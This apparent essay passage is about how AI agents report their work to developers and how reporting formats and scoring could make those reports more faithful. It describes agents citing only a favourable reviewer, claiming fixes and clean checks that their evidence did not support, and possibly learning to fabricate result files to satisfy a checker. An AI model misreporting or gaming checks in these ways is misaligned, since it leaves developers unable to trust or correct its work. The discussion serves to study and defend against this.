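An agent can also mislead readers by choosing which evidence to mention. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents with "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper it could not see, then asked the paper's authors to grade its attempt. They did this for two papers, giving an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each.

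*AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had requested automated reviews while they worked, and these raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave it too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

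A link to a favorable review would pass a check that the evidence exists, but it can still mislead a reader who doesn't know about the other reviews. A reporting format could instead require the latest verdict from every reviewer the agent consulted. Software could then compare those verdicts with the log.

The agents also tended to respond to criticism by adding caveats to their findings instead of designing better experiments. One grader called the writing "dense and heavily hedged" and found it hard to tell what the agent had done. Caveats can evidently become padding, like the stock disclaimers in model cards.

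Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The setup also required a paper, so an agent without a good answer could not simply report that it had failed. A rerun of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same problems, which makes it less likely that they came from one model or its tools.

### How developers use reports

Few users of coding agents read as closely as the graders did. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched their agents work and did most of their checking afterward. To save time, many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some skimmed the agent's summary of its changes, and one was satisfied that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". Developers who didn't know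 a programming library or language sometimes just trusted the agent.

The developers checked agents' work more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Several also said that each correction adds review work, because an agent asked to fix one fault may change other things too, and the developer then has to review everything again.

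The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one company. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so people who give agents longer jobs probably rely on summaries even more. A report for these readers has to put the evidence beside the claim, where someone skimming will see it.

### Four fields for a claim

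Yang and colleagues propose that any claim of completed or working software should identify four things: the artifact and version it concerns, the conditions the agent tested, the record that supports it and what remains unchecked. Take the plug-in that hung after an agent had promised it would start normally. In four fields, the agent's claim would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact and version | The rebuilt plug-in, with an identifier for that build |
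| Conditions tested | Startup by itself, with a stand-in for the real client |
| Supporting record | The test log, showing that startup finished in 19 milliseconds |
| Not yet checked | Startup inside OpenCode, the program that uses the plug-in |

The agent could then have reported that the plug-in started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in, and that startup in OpenCode "remains to be checked". The user might still have tried the plug-in and seen it hang, but would have known that this was the first real test.

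Each field guards against a different error. In another session, an agent said that its fix was "already on that PR" (pull request), but the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Giving the version would have exposed this. In a third, an agent ran a code checker and filtered its output to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but the line shows only that the check ran, and a later check found a formatting error. A reader who saw the line beside the claim could have noticed that it didn't support the claim. A link to the full output would be safer still, because the agent had chosen which line to keep.

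An agent can also fill in the fields without giving much information. "Not yet checked: unusual cases" would fit any job, whereas a user who reads "startup inside OpenCode" knows what to try next. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether the fields change what people accept.

Agents that continue the work may also rely on these claims. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing each claim separately from its evidence and from the result of checking it. A later check can then overturn a claim without deleting the original, so people can still see what earlier decisions relied on.

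### Three reports of the same work

If a developer rewards reports only for containing no false claims, an agent can do well by claiming almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one over-hedged. All three should get the same credit for the task, but the faithful report should get the highest score for reporting.

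Suppose the library agent corrects the date comparison, adds a test for it and runs only that test, which passes. Before seeing any report, the developer lists four facts that the librarian needs: the comparison was corrected, a test was added, that test passed, and the other 42 tests have not been run. One scoring method deducts 3 points for each unfaithful claim. Another makes the same deduction but also gives 1 point for each listed fact that the report includes.

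| Report | Penalties only | Penalties and needed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated: "I corrected the date comparison and added a test. All 43 tests pass." | −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Faithful: "I corrected the date comparison and added a test, which passes. I haven't run the other 42." | 0 | 4 |
| Over-hedged: "I corrected the date comparison, but it may not work and needs more testing." | 0 | 1 |

The second method, unlike the first, can distinguish the faithful report from the over-hedged one. Because the developer fixed the list in advance, extra sentences add nothing to the score. But someone has to write a new list for every job, and a poor list would bring back the problems of incomplete rubrics.

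The test is also an easy way to screen a judge before using it in training. Advani's judges usually preferred a false claim of success to an honest admission of failure, so they would probably have failed the test.

Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the task score separate from the report score. If a developer adds them together, an agent can make up for a misleading report with better code. Confessions already have a separate reward, and a developer could give work reports one too. Nobody has yet shown that training on such scores makes reports more faithful without slowing the work.

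### What checking costs

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a careful reader of an AI-written research report spends the most effort tracing each claim to its evidence. They propose measuring this effort directly, along with how many claims have evidence attached, whether the evidence supports them and whether the report discloses conflicting evidence. Counting links alone would not be enough, because an agent can add more of them.

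Links save time only if reviewers can choose which to follow. Yang and colleagues suggest focusing on claims that determine what people merge, deploy or build on. A librarian with ten minutes could open the evidence for the fee rule and the tests and skip a claim about tidier comments. After a correction, the report could also list which earlier results no longer apply because the code has changed. That would address the developers' complaint about having to review everything again, if software compiled the list from the changed files.

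Software can reject some irrelevant links. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) rejects any claim that doesn't point to a specific place in the records. An automatic check then verifies the claim only if it states exactly the fact tested. So a passing test would verify "the due-date test passed" but not "the fee is now correct".

This strictness leaves many claims unchecked. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a system in which an agent translates the claims in research papers into statements that a program can check. With the system's basic set of relations, the agent translated 24 claims and skipped 219. A reviewer accepted 18 of the 24 translations as faithful. About half of the skipped claims needed a relation the system lacked, often because they stated the size of an effect, such as a 31.3-fold reduction in cost. People or more flexible models would have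 to check the skipped claims.

Yang and colleagues warn that using a checker as a reward may teach agents to evade it. During development, Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker was open to this because it treated the agent's finished paper as evidence for the numbers in that paper. They fixed this by excluding prose and code, but the checker still accepts result files as evidence, and these usually come from programs the agent wrote. An agent rewarded for certified numbers could learn to produce a result file that matches its paper. Logs that the agent can't edit would make this harder, but if a program printed an invented result, the log would still accurately record that output.

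It is safer to use such a checker to choose which claims people should examine than to use it as a reward. A developer who does use one as a reward could watch for evasion by keeping a second checker out of training, as in the rubric experiments, and by having people inspect a random sample of reports.
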